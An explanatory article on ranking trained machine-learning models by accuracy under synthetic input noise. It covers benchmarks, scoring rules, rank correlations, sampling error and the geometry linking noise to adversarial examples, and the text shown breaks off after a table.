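# Ranking trained models under input noise, and whether the ranking predicts real-world performance

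## What does it mean to rank trained models under input noise?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into an output, such as a label or a transcript. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that determine how it does this, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers then measure the model's accuracy, its share of right answers on test examples held back from training. These test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, but inputs in daily use often differ because cameras age, rooms echo and people mistype. A difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later is called a distribution shift, and a model is robust to the extent that it maintains its performance under such a shift.

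A noise test is an easy way to compare the robustness of several trained models. The tester adds random noise, blur or typing errors to the test inputs, runs every model on them without further training, and ranks the models from best to worst. The resulting noise ranking is useful for choosing a model if the order would be much the same on real inputs.

### Fixed models

A noise test evaluates trained models whose parameters stay fixed throughout. In a small recent example, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) trained networks on five data sets, ranging from yearly cancer death rates to handwritten digits. They then added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the test inputs and recorded how the prediction error grew. The tester only has to send inputs and read outputs, so the network can be treated as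 a black box. Levene and Harris added noise to numerical measurements but left categories such as gender alone, because changing a category alters the meaning of the record. Any noise test needs a similar rule, because the noise must not change the right answer.

There are practical reasons to test models without retraining them. Retraining a large model is expensive, and customers who can use a model only through a supplier's interface don't have its parameters or training data. Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that even evaluators with more access may not know what data a model was trained on if its text or images were scraped from the web. Often, people only need to choose among finished models. Testing finished models also makes large comparisons possible. *Measuring Robustness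 to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 existing classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions.

### Synthetic and natural shift

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness. If a program adds grain to a sharp photograph of a dog, the shift is synthetic, and only the grain changes. A photograph of another dog, taken in a dim room where the camera itself produces grain, belongs to a natural shift, and it will also differ from the first photograph in pose, background and light.

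For speech, Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2015) built both kinds of test in *The third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge*. Twelve people read sentences aloud to a tablet computer on a bus, in a café, at a street junction and in a pedestrian area. They also read in a sound-isolated booth, and the organisers mixed this booth speech with background noise recovered from the live recordings to make a simulated test set of equal size. This kind of mixing adds bus noise but doesn't reproduce how people behave on a bus. Barker and colleagues noticed that passengers tended to speak more quietly to avoid being overheard and had trouble holding the tablet steady.

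*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested translation models on artificial and natural spelling errors. The artificial errors swapped neighbouring letters ("noise" becomes "nosie") or replaced a letter with an adjacent key ("noide"). The natural errors were misspellings that people had made, collected from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays. Belinkov and Bisk had no translated texts that already contained such errors, so they inserted the misspellings into clean sentences wherever they had one for a word, which altered 40 to 51 per cent of the words in their test sets. Because the misspellings were inserted into clean text, this too is a synthetic shift by the strict definition. Many speech tests similarly add real street or room noise digitally to a clean recording.

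Building a natural test set requires gathering and labelling new data. Altering images that already have labels takes far less work, so researchers often use synthetic robustness as a stand-in for natural robustness, according to *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021). Synthetic tests also give researchers control over what changes in the input. A crowdsourced recording may combine a poor microphone, background noise and an unfamiliar accent, and *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) notes that a bad score on such recordings does not show which of these caused it.

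### Three claims about noise

Discussions of noise tests often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The fragility claim is that noise lowers accuracy. This is easy to confirm, but it does not help with choosing between models, since noise might lower their accuracy equally. The drop-size claim is that the size of a model's accuracy drop under noise indicates how large its drop will be in real use. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy (accuracy on the ordinary, unaltered test set) minus accuracy under a shift. The ranking claim is that the order of the models under noise matches their order in real use.

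If noise predicted every drop exactly, the ranking would follow by subtraction. The reverse does not hold, as four models with invented percentages show.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Drop under noise | Accuracy in real use | Drop in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 71 | 19 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 86 | 62 | 24 | 79 | 7 |
| C | 82 | 60 | 22 | 73 | 9 |
| D | 78 | 45 | 33 | 72 | 6 |

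By accuracy, the order is A, B, C, D both under noise and in real use, so a buyer who chose A based on the noise test chose well. But the average drop in accuracy is 24.5 points under noise and 8 in real use, and D, which has the largest drop under noise, has the smallest in real use. Ranking the models by smallest drop in real use would put D first, even though it is the least accurate.

Taori and colleagues make a similar point with two hypothetical models. Under a shift, one model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent and the other's from 90 to 76. They would call the first more robust, yet the second is still slightly more accurate after the shift. Anyone ranking models under noise therefore has to state whether the models are ordered by accuracy or by how much accuracy they lose.

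### Measuring agreement

Three correlation coefficients are in common use for comparing two sets of scores, and each runs from -1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. For scores x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

In the table, Pearson's r between accuracy under noise and accuracy in real use is 0.83. It is below 1 because the gaps between models differ (B and C are two points apart under noise and six in real use), even though the order is the same. The correlation between the two columns of drops is -0.91.

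Spearman's coefficient ignores the gaps and uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

All four models keep their rank by accuracy, so every d is zero and the coefficient is 1. Kendall's coefficient, usually written τ (tau), goes through the models pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they disagree, and with no ties

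τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Four models make six pairs. All six are concordant here, so τ is also 1.

If C and D had swapped places in real use, two models would each be one rank out, so Σd² would be 2 and Spearman's coefficient would fall to 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Five pairs would agree and one would not, giving a Kendall's τ of 4/6, or 0.67. StatsRef's *Rank correlation* gives the same value for this arrangement of four items. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a Spearman of 0.8 in one study does not indicate better agreement than a Kendall of 0.67 in another. With few models, a perfect match can also easily occur by chance. Four models can finish in only 24 orders, so a random ranking would match the real one about 4 per cent of the time.

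Clean accuracy also ranks the models in the table A, B, C, D, so the buyer learned nothing new from the noise test. This is realistic. Hardt writes that model rankings carry over from one data set to another to a surprising degree, while the accuracy figures do not. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) compared classifiers on the original ImageNet test images and on newly collected ones. On one version of the new set, none of the top thirteen models on the original moved by more than one place. Clean accuracy already gives the buyer a predicted ranking, so a noise test, however little effort it takes, is worth running only if it predicts better.

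Belinkov and Bisk scored three kinds of translation system by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. In German, keyboard typos put the systems in the same order as human misspellings did, a τ of 1. In Czech the order was exactly reversed, a τ of -1, so the system that scored worst on typos scored best on human misspellings. Ranking by clean score would have given a τ of 1/3 in both languages. Three systems are far too few to settle whether the ranking claim holds, but the Czech result shows that it can't be taken for granted.

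### Where the practice came from

Researchers first used input noise to train networks. In the early 1990s they added a fresh random vector to an input each time the network trained on it, to keep the network from fitting individual data points too closely. Sietsma and Dow (1991) found in experiments that this could improve results on new data. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) explained why. When the noise is small, training with it has the same effect as training without it and adding a penalty to the error. The penalty grows with the variance of the noise and with the squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input, so it favours networks whose outputs change gently. A noise test, by contrast, uses noise to measure a trained model without changing it.

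Speech researchers had test sets of noisy audio by 2000. Testing on noisy inputs became standard in image classification with ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, none tailored to the model by an adversary, to ImageNet's validation images. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of each image.

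| Group | Corruptions | Real conditions they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted windows, a fast-moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, stretched image regions, enlarged low-resolution images, file compression |

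Algorithms generate all of the corruptions, including the weather effects. A fractal procedure draws the fog, for example, and makes a different cloud for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the set for testing existing networks and asked researchers not to train on it. They also meant it to help people choose between models, and their abstract describes the benchmark as "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications".

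In Hendrycks and Dietterich's first results, later networks did better on corrupted images largely because they did better on images in general. The two researchers scored seven networks, from AlexNet (2012) to the much stronger ResNet-50, by average error across the corruptions relative to AlexNet's. Going by the figures in their table, the rankings on ImageNet-C and on clean images disagree on only 2 of the 21 pairs, a τ of 0.81. After adjusting for clean error, they also found a negligible difference in how much accuracy AlexNet and ResNet lost to corruption.

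Other fields have followed ImageNet-C's approach, and Shah and colleagues cite it among the precedents for their speech benchmark. For images, *LAION-C* (2025) proposes a replacement with six new distortions, on the grounds that web-scraped training sets already contain blur, compression artefacts and most of the other ImageNet-C corruptions. Recent models get near-perfect scores on benchmarks of that generation, but it is unclear whether this is because they handle unfamiliar images better or because their training data included these distortions.

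## How is the test run and scored?

The tester must choose the perturbations, their strength, the number of noise draws and the score that summarizes each model's answers. These choices can change the result. Two testers with the same models and noisy images can get opposite rankings if they score the answers differently.

### Making the noisy inputs

*Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), which proposes adding noise to the inputs of language models that act as judges, warns that a pass holds only for the family of noise tested. Testers can support a broader claim by using more kinds of perturbation. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues test forecasting models on eight kinds of sensor fault, including drift, spikes, random noise, stuck readings and missing data. They corrupt only the past readings given to a model and leave the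 future values it has to predict unchanged, so any rise in error comes from the fault.

The tester must also choose how strong the noise is. Noise of 5 units would be enormous for a body temperature but trivial for a cholesterol reading, so testers usually scale noise to each feature's own spread. Levene and Harris draw the noise for feature j from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ·s_j, where s_j is the feature's standard deviation in the data and σ sets the noise level for all features. At σ = 0.1, the noise added to each numeric feature has one-tenth of that feature's standard deviation. If a feature takes only whole numbers, they round the result. They also vary the probability that each value receives noise, from 25 to 100 per cent.

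Adding noise to each feature separately can produce implausible records, such as a very tall patient with a child's weight. *Noise-Response Calibration* uses two versions of the noise, with each feature's variance the same in both. One adds independent noise to each feature, and the other preserves the correlations between features in the training data. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) also preserves these correlations. Unlike Levene and Harris's test, its method also alters categorical features, using a distance-like measure to keep the changes small.

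A single draw of noise may happen to spare an image or to spoil it. For an input x with right answer y, the tester would like to know the probability that model f answers correctly over all possible draws of the noise ε:

p(x) = P[f(x + ε) = y].

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) calls a probability of this kind "average-case robustness". The plain Monte Carlo method estimates it by drawing the noise M times and taking the share of right answers. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, however many features the input has. If the true probability is 80 per cent, 100 draws give a standard error of 4 points and 400 draws give 2. Sampling takes a lot of computation for large data sets, and *Efficient Estimation of Local Robustness of Machine Learning Models*, by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, gives formulas that approximate the probability without it.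 A ranking needs less precision for each input, because errors on different inputs partly cancel when the tester averages over the test set.

Every model should receive the same noisy inputs, so that none gets easier noise by chance. ImageNet-C ensures this because testers download the corrupted images as files. Testers who generate their own noise have to save either the altered inputs or the random seeds. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, report that they did not keep the seeds for each image. Anyone repeating their test of 44 image classifiers can follow the same procedure but may not get the same pixels.

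### A bound on the error

Levene and Harris measure error instead of accuracy. For n test inputs x_i with true values y_i, the mean squared error of a network NN under noise ε is

MSE_ε = (1/n) Σ (y_i − NN(x_i + ε))².

Classification models are scored with the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the true labels and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time).

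Because the noise is random, the error varies from draw to draw. Levene and Harris summarise it with an upper bound θ, the smallest number for which

P(MSE_ε ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

They set α to 0.05, so the error stays at or below θ in at least 95 per cent of draws, and they estimate θ by Monte Carlo. With 1,000 draws, the estimate would be roughly the 950th smallest error. They repeat this for values of σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, divide each θ by the clean error, and plot the result against σ as a "robustness curve". The curves closely follow an S-shaped function that often describes growth. The error typically rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once the noise has obscured the signal.

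The table gives their results with noise added to every numeric value. The last column is their index of overall robustness, where higher is better.

| Data set | Clean error | σ at which the bound doubles the clean error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 10.19 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 12.82 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
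| Heart disease diagnosis | 0.106 | Not reached (1.94 times at σ = 1) | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The only input for cancer deaths is the calendar year, which runs from 1990 to 2020. Noise with a standard deviation of about half a year doubles the bound. For heart disease, even noise as spread out as the data does not quite double it. These multiples depend heavily on the starting error. Doubling the digit network's error brings it to about 0.027, far below the heart-disease network's error on clean data.

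The index ranks the data sets in nearly the reverse of their order by doubling point. The two orders disagree on eight of the ten pairs of data sets, a Kendall's τ of -0.6, and the data set whose error doubles soonest is ranked as the most robust. This happens because Levene and Harris rescale the curves to compare them by shape alone. They stretch each curve to run from 0 to 1 between its own floor and ceiling, then measure the share of the σ range over which it lies below each of the others. The fitted ceiling for cancer deaths is 242 times the clean error. At σ = 1 the error is already about 94 times the clean error, but this is only 39 per cent of the way to the ceiling, so the index treats the damage as late. The ceiling for heart disease is only 2.2 times the clean error. The index therefore depends on the noise level at which the damage occurs but not on its size, which makes it a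 poor guide for choosing a model.

Levene and Harris trained one network for each data set, so their results rank five different tasks. Choosing a model would require curves for several networks on the same task. The cancer and flu sets have only 31 data points each, and Levene and Harris tested the networks on the same points they used for training.

The 95 per cent also applies only to the noise drawn. In the formula for θ, the noise varies while the test inputs, the right answers and the shape of the noise all stay fixed. If a hospital's new scanner reads consistently high, the calculation does not account for that shift, so the error could exceed the bound every day even though the bound would be just as tight.

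### Competing scores

The tester runs every model on the clean inputs and on every noisy version of them. Each model f then has a clean accuracy, acc₁(f), and an accuracy under noise averaged over all corruptions and severities, acc₂(f). The two simplest scores are acc₂(f) and the accuracy drop, acc₁(f) − acc₂(f).

Hendrycks and Dietterich score models on ImageNet-C by mean corruption error (mCE), which adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Fog, for instance, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. If E_{s,c}(f) is the error rate of f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

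CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet),

where the sums run over the five severities. The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which uses the rise in error:

Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [E_{s,c}(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)].

The two scores rank ResNet-50 and AlexNet in opposite orders. ResNet-50 does better on mCE (76.7 against 100) but worse on relative mCE (105 against 100). It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its error had more room to rise because its clean error is 23.9 per cent, against AlexNet's 43.5.

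An average can hide a collapse on one corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, therefore includes the largest drop over all 133 of its settings:

worst-case drop = max over c and s of [acc₁(f) − acc_{c,s}(f)],

where acc_{c,s}(f) is the accuracy on corruption c at severity s. It also includes the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

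Windmann and colleagues divide a model's error under the worst of their eight faults by its error on clean data. They also report both errors separately, and the best model often differs across the three measures. On readings from electricity transformers, a different model comes first on each measure. A low ratio is easier to achieve when the error on clean data is high. Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecaster, has the second-lowest ratio on both the air-quality and the wind-turbine data, but on clean data from those sources it does no better than a rule that repeats the last reading.

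The ranking also depends on how scores for different corruptions are combined. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth from images, compares the average, the median and the Schulze method, a voting procedure that combines the separate rankings for each corruption. GMFlow ranks second by the average and fifth by the other two. It never does very badly on any corruption, but it is seldom among the best.

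*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) scores a model by how many places it gains or loses between the clean ranking and the noisy one. If accuracy falls roughly linearly as noise grows, a model that declines slowly will eventually overtake a more accurate one that declines quickly, and the score counts these changes in order. Its weakness is that the model with the best clean accuracy can't gain any places.

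Taori and colleagues take clean accuracy into account more fully. Their effective robustness is the accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's clean accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The function β gives the expected accuracy. It is based on standard models, trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any technique meant to improve robustness. Each model's clean and shifted accuracy, p, is converted to its logit, log[p/(1 − p)], which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. A straight line fitted to these logits predicts the logit of shifted accuracy from the logit of clean accuracy. Converting the prediction back into a percentage gives β. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

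Their two hypothetical models show how much the ranking depends on the choice of score. Under the shift, P's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent and Q's from 90 to 76. The corruption error calculation assumes that the reference model gets half the shifted inputs wrong. The effective robustness calculation assumes that the fitted line, β, lowers the logit of every model's accuracy by 0.7, so it predicts 66.5 per cent for P and 81.7 for Q.

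| Score | Model P | Model Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the shift | 75 | 76 | Q |
| Corruption error (lower is better) | 50 | 48 | Q |
| Accuracy drop (lower is better) | 5 | 14 | P |
| Shifted error divided by clean error (lower is better) | 1.25 | 2.4 | P |
| Effective robustness | +8.5 | −5.7 | P |

The last row uses an invented baseline, but the order hardly depends on it. P's lead in effective robustness is β(90) − β(80) − 1 percentage points, so P is ahead whenever the accuracy that the baseline predicts under the shift rises by more than one point as clean accuracy goes from 80% to 90%.

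Q is still the better choice for someone who will use the model on inputs like the shifted ones, because it gets one more answer in a hundred right. A researcher has reason to study P, because whatever keeps its accuracy so steady might be worth building into a better model.

High effective robustness does not make a technique useful, because the technique might lower accuracy on clean and shifted data alike. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure. If f′ is model f with the technique applied, then

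relative robustness = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

The two measures clearly conflicted on a set of video frames, where each model's score depended on its worst answer among neighbouring frames. Models with adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead the model) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged -8.5 points, so the ordinary models were more accurate even under the shift.

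### Clean accuracy as a confounder

Clean accuracy can be a confounder, a third quantity that makes two others rise and fall together. Models with high clean accuracy tend to do well both on noisy inputs and in real use. Accuracy under noise can therefore correlate strongly with accuracy in real use even if how well a model handles noise is unrelated to how well it handles real conditions.

Taori and colleagues suspect that this happened in an earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on images with altered colours and robustness across neighbouring video frames. When Taori and colleagues accounted for clean accuracy, they found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They suggest that the results may also differ because the two groups prepared their video data differently.

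The clean ranking is therefore the baseline, and the noise test can improve on it only for pairs of models that the two rankings order differently. There may be few such pairs, judging by the accuracies that Taori and colleagues list for individual models. Five ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, rank in the same order on clean and on corrupted images. When four DenseNets, a related design, are added, the two rankings disagree on 6 of the 36 pairs. In five of those six, a DenseNet overtakes a ResNet that has higher clean accuracy. The noise test would help a buyer choose between these models if the DenseNets also did better in real use, and would mislead the buyer otherwise.

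Wei and colleagues had results for 44 classifiers on pictures that had been displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again. They predicted each classifier's accuracy under the milder of these conditions, using a formula fitted to other families of models. With clean accuracy alone, the predictions were off by an average of 4.87 points for screens and 6.62 for prints. Adding measurements from a test with nine synthetic corruptions reduced the average errors to 2.69 and 3.03 points.

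This is a substantial improvement, and good evidence that a noise test can improve predictions. The noise may not account for all of it, however, because the added measurements included the models' confidence on clean images as well as their results on corrupted ones. In addition, Wei and colleagues predicted accuracy figures, and better predictions of these do not necessarily change the order of the models.

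### Sampling error in ranks

A ranking looks exact even when luck could account for the gaps between the scores. Another sample of test inputs would give slightly different accuracies, and models with similar scores might swap places. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models through the difference in their scores on each question. Let d_i be 1 if only model A is right on input i, -1 if only model B is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the gap in accuracy over n inputs is then

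SE = √[Var(d)/n].

If A alone is right on a share u of the inputs and B alone on a share v, the gap is u − v and the variance is u + v − (u − v)². Inputs that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to u or v. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula based on the two accuracies p_A and p_B and the correlation r between the models' right answers:

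Var(d) = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2r√[p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)].

The standard error is smaller when the models succeed and fail on the same inputs more often. Using the same noisy inputs for every model helps, because noise that makes one model fail will often make another fail too.

Suppose that under noise, model A scores 76 per cent and model B scores 75 per cent, with only A right on 5.5 per cent of the inputs and only B right on 4.5 per cent. The variance of the per-input difference in correctness is then 0.10 − 0.0001 = 0.0999.

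| | 1,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap, in points | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 95 per cent interval for the gap, in points | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.72 to 1.28 |
| Standard error without pairing, in points | 1.92 | 0.27 |

With 1,000 inputs, two equally good models would show a gap of at least one point, in either direction, 32 per cent of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes such a result as very weak evidence. The usual threshold is a gap 1.96 times its standard error, which would take about 3,800 inputs to reach here. With 50,000 inputs, a one-point gap shows beyond reasonable doubt that the models differ.

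With 1,000 inputs, whether a one-point gap in accuracy passes the threshold depends on how similar the models are. It passes only if one model is right and the other wrong on fewer than about 2.6 per cent of the inputs. This could happen with two versions of the same network but is unlikely with unrelated designs. With 50,000 inputs, the gap between 75 and 76 per cent accuracy passes however much the models differ.

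These figures count separate inputs. A tester with 1,000 photographs and 50 noisy versions of each has 50,000 predictions, but predictions for versions of the same photograph tend to be right or wrong together, so the standard error has to account for this clustering. In Miller's analysis of a reading test with several questions on each passage, accounting for clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

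Drawing noise more than once per photograph reduces the variance of a model's score, but only up to a limit. Miller calculates the reduction from asking a language model the same question K times, and the same algebra applies to K draws of noise. If the model's chance of getting a photograph right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the photographs, K draws multiply the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two draws cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of draws can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of photographs, and only using more photographs will reduce it.

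The more models a ranking includes, the more pairs are likely to look different by chance. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and even if all twenty were equally good, nine or ten pairs would be expected to pass the 1.96 threshold. It is safer to report models as tied when the test can't separate them.

The standard error also leaves out random variation in training. When Windmann and colleagues repeated their training and tuning with three different random seeds, the top design on each measure stayed the same, though the order of the others could change. Someone choosing among models that are already trained can ignore this variation, but a researcher who wants to claim that one design is more robust than another needs to train each design several times.

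## Why might noise predict real shift, and when must it fail?

With enough test inputs, a tester can be nearly certain that one model beats another under noise. This helps someone choose a model only if the same factors determine which model does better in real use. For simple models, a little algebra shows what a noise test measures and what it can't detect.

### Distance and direction

A linear classifier that sorts machine parts into "faulty" and "sound" multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers "faulty" if the score is above zero. The inputs that score exactly zero form its decision boundary, which is a line for two input numbers and a plane for three. Let w be the list of weights and |w| its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The margin m of a correctly classified input is how far its score would have to move for the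 answer to change.

The tester now adds independent Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation s, to every input number. The score changes by w·ε, which means each weight times its own noise, added up. A sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, and this one has mean 0 and standard deviation s|w|. The answer flips when the change exceeds m in the wrong direction, so

P(flip) = Φ(−m/(s|w|)),

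where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The ratio m/|w| is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Noise flips 15.9 per cent of answers at a distance of s, 2.3 per cent at 2s and about 0.1 per cent at 3s. For linear classifiers, then, a noise test measures how far the test inputs lie from the boundary.

Real changes often push every input the same way, as when an ageing lamp darkens every photograph. If the shift adds the same vector d to each input, the score changes by

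w·d = |w||d| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between d and w. Only the component of d along w counts. An input at distance 1 from the boundary keeps its answer under a shift of length 100 that runs parallel to the boundary, but a shift of length 1.1 straight towards the boundary flips it every time. The noise test gives this input the same chance of flipping in both cases.

Noise would still be a fair stand-in if the direction of the shift were unrelated to the model. In D dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√D along any given w, so a random shift of length 5.5 moves a small colour image of 3,072 numbers only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. These components are close to Gaussian when D is large, so the flip formula applies with s = |d|/√D. But a trained model's weights follow the patterns that separated the classes in the training data, and a real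 change may alter those same patterns.

### The nearest error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. For a linear classifier, the shortest such alteration goes straight to the boundary, so its length is m/|w|. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, read the flip formula backwards to get this length from the error rate p under noise:

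distance to the nearest error = −s·Φ⁻¹(p).

If a model's error rate is 1 per cent at s = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. On an image of 3,072 numbers, the noise typically has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a tiny change chosen to cause an error.

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that a random direction still requires a perturbation about √D times as long as the shortest adversarial one, where D is the number of input dimensions. The proof requires the boundary to be flat enough. Its measure of curvature uses the largest ball that touches the boundary at each point and fits inside one class's region. The curvature is one divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, and the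 maximum curvature the proof allows shrinks in proportion to 1/D. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √D scaling for linear classifiers with random weights.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied perturbations that are partly random and partly aimed. They picked k random directions and looked for the most damaging perturbation that combined them, which was about √(D/k) times as long as the shortest adversarial one. On four image networks, the average length was within 10 per cent of this prediction. When k is 1 per cent of D, the factor is only 10, compared with nearly 400 for purely random noise on an ImageNet-sized picture, so a perturbation needs only a little aim to do far more damage than random noise of the same length.

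Ford and colleagues tested the straight-boundary formula on ordinary networks and on networks trained to be robust. For each image, they compared the noise level that caused 1 per cent errors with the distance to the nearest error a search could find. For most images, that distance was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, noise with s = 0.08 made the network label a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one reasonably close, at 0.189. But a search that allowed any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. So knowing how often noise causes one kind of error can tell us little about how near another kind is.

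The approximation fails when the boundary bends sharply within the region the noise reaches. Ford and colleagues found this in a handwritten-digit classifier trained on adversarial examples. The classifier resisted small adversarial changes, apparently by learning to cut off pixel values at a threshold. Under Gaussian noise, however, it got only 78.2 per cent of digits right, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. A noise test would therefore rank the two networks in the opposite order from an adversarial test.

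The link between errors under noise and the distance to the nearest error holds however curved the decision boundary is. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier errs on a share p of the noisy versions of an image, with p below a half, then at least half of those noisy versions lie within −s·Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. Many errors under noise therefore prove that other errors are close by, but few errors under noise do not prove that the rest are far away.

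### Regression

A regression model predicts a number, so it has no boundary to cross. Let f(x) be the prediction of a smooth model, y the right value and e = f(x) − y the error. Let g be the gradient, the list of slopes of f with respect to each input number, and let H be the table of its second derivatives, which describe how the prediction bends. For small noise,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε + ½ Σ H_ij ε_i ε_j.

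Subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. The terms with a single ε vanish because the noise has mean zero. To order s², this leaves

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ e² + s²|g|² + s²eh,

where h is the sum of the second derivatives H_ii. The middle term is the gradient term, the penalty on steep slopes that Bishop found in training with noise. It applies to slopes in any direction.

In training, the last term drops out because the errors of the best-fitting function average to zero at each x. (Bishop prints this term with half its proper weight, but that doesn't affect the result once the term drops out.) A fixed model's errors need not average to zero, so the term can remain, and noise can lower a biased model's measured error. Suppose f(x) = 1 − x² and the correct value at x = 0 is 0. The squared error is 1 on the clean input but averages 0.98 under noise with s = 0.1, because the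 model's output peaks above the correct value at x = 0 and noise lowers it.

Under a fixed shift d, with bending ignored, the squared error becomes

e² + 2e(g·d) + (g·d)².

The term with a single d does not cancel, so a shift can reduce or increase an existing error. The direction of the slopes matters as well as their size. Suppose one model has a slope of 3 on temperature and 0 on pressure, and another has slopes of 1 and 2. Noise adds 9s² to the squared error of the first and 5s² to that of the second, so the second looks safer. If the pressure gauge then drifts by one unit, the first model's prediction does not change, while the second's moves by 2.

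Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Models Out Of Line* (2022), tested how well slopes predict accuracy on new images. They took three network designs for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and removed 50 to 95 per cent of the weights by several methods. For each network they measured the size of the Jacobian, a classifier's counterpart of the gradient. They compared predictors by R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line accounts for. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, clean accuracy was a much better predictor than the Jacobian, with an average R² of 0.59 to 0.87, depending on the removal method, against 0.16 to 0.36. Slopes evidently carry some information, though, because on pixelated images the Jacobian did better than clean accuracy for one removal method, at 0.75 against 0.61.

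### A reversal

Two linear classifiers show how badly a noise ranking can fail. Model A relies on a stable feature, such as an object's shape, whose relation to the right answer is the same everywhere. Model B relies on an unstable feature, such as the background, which happens to correlate with the right answer in the available data. Each model has a single weight of magnitude 1. A has a margin of 1 on every input, and B has a margin of 2 because its feature is more distinct.

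| Error rate, per cent | Model A (stable) | Model B (unstable) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Noise with s = 1 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| Field, where the unstable feature changes sign | 0 | 100 |

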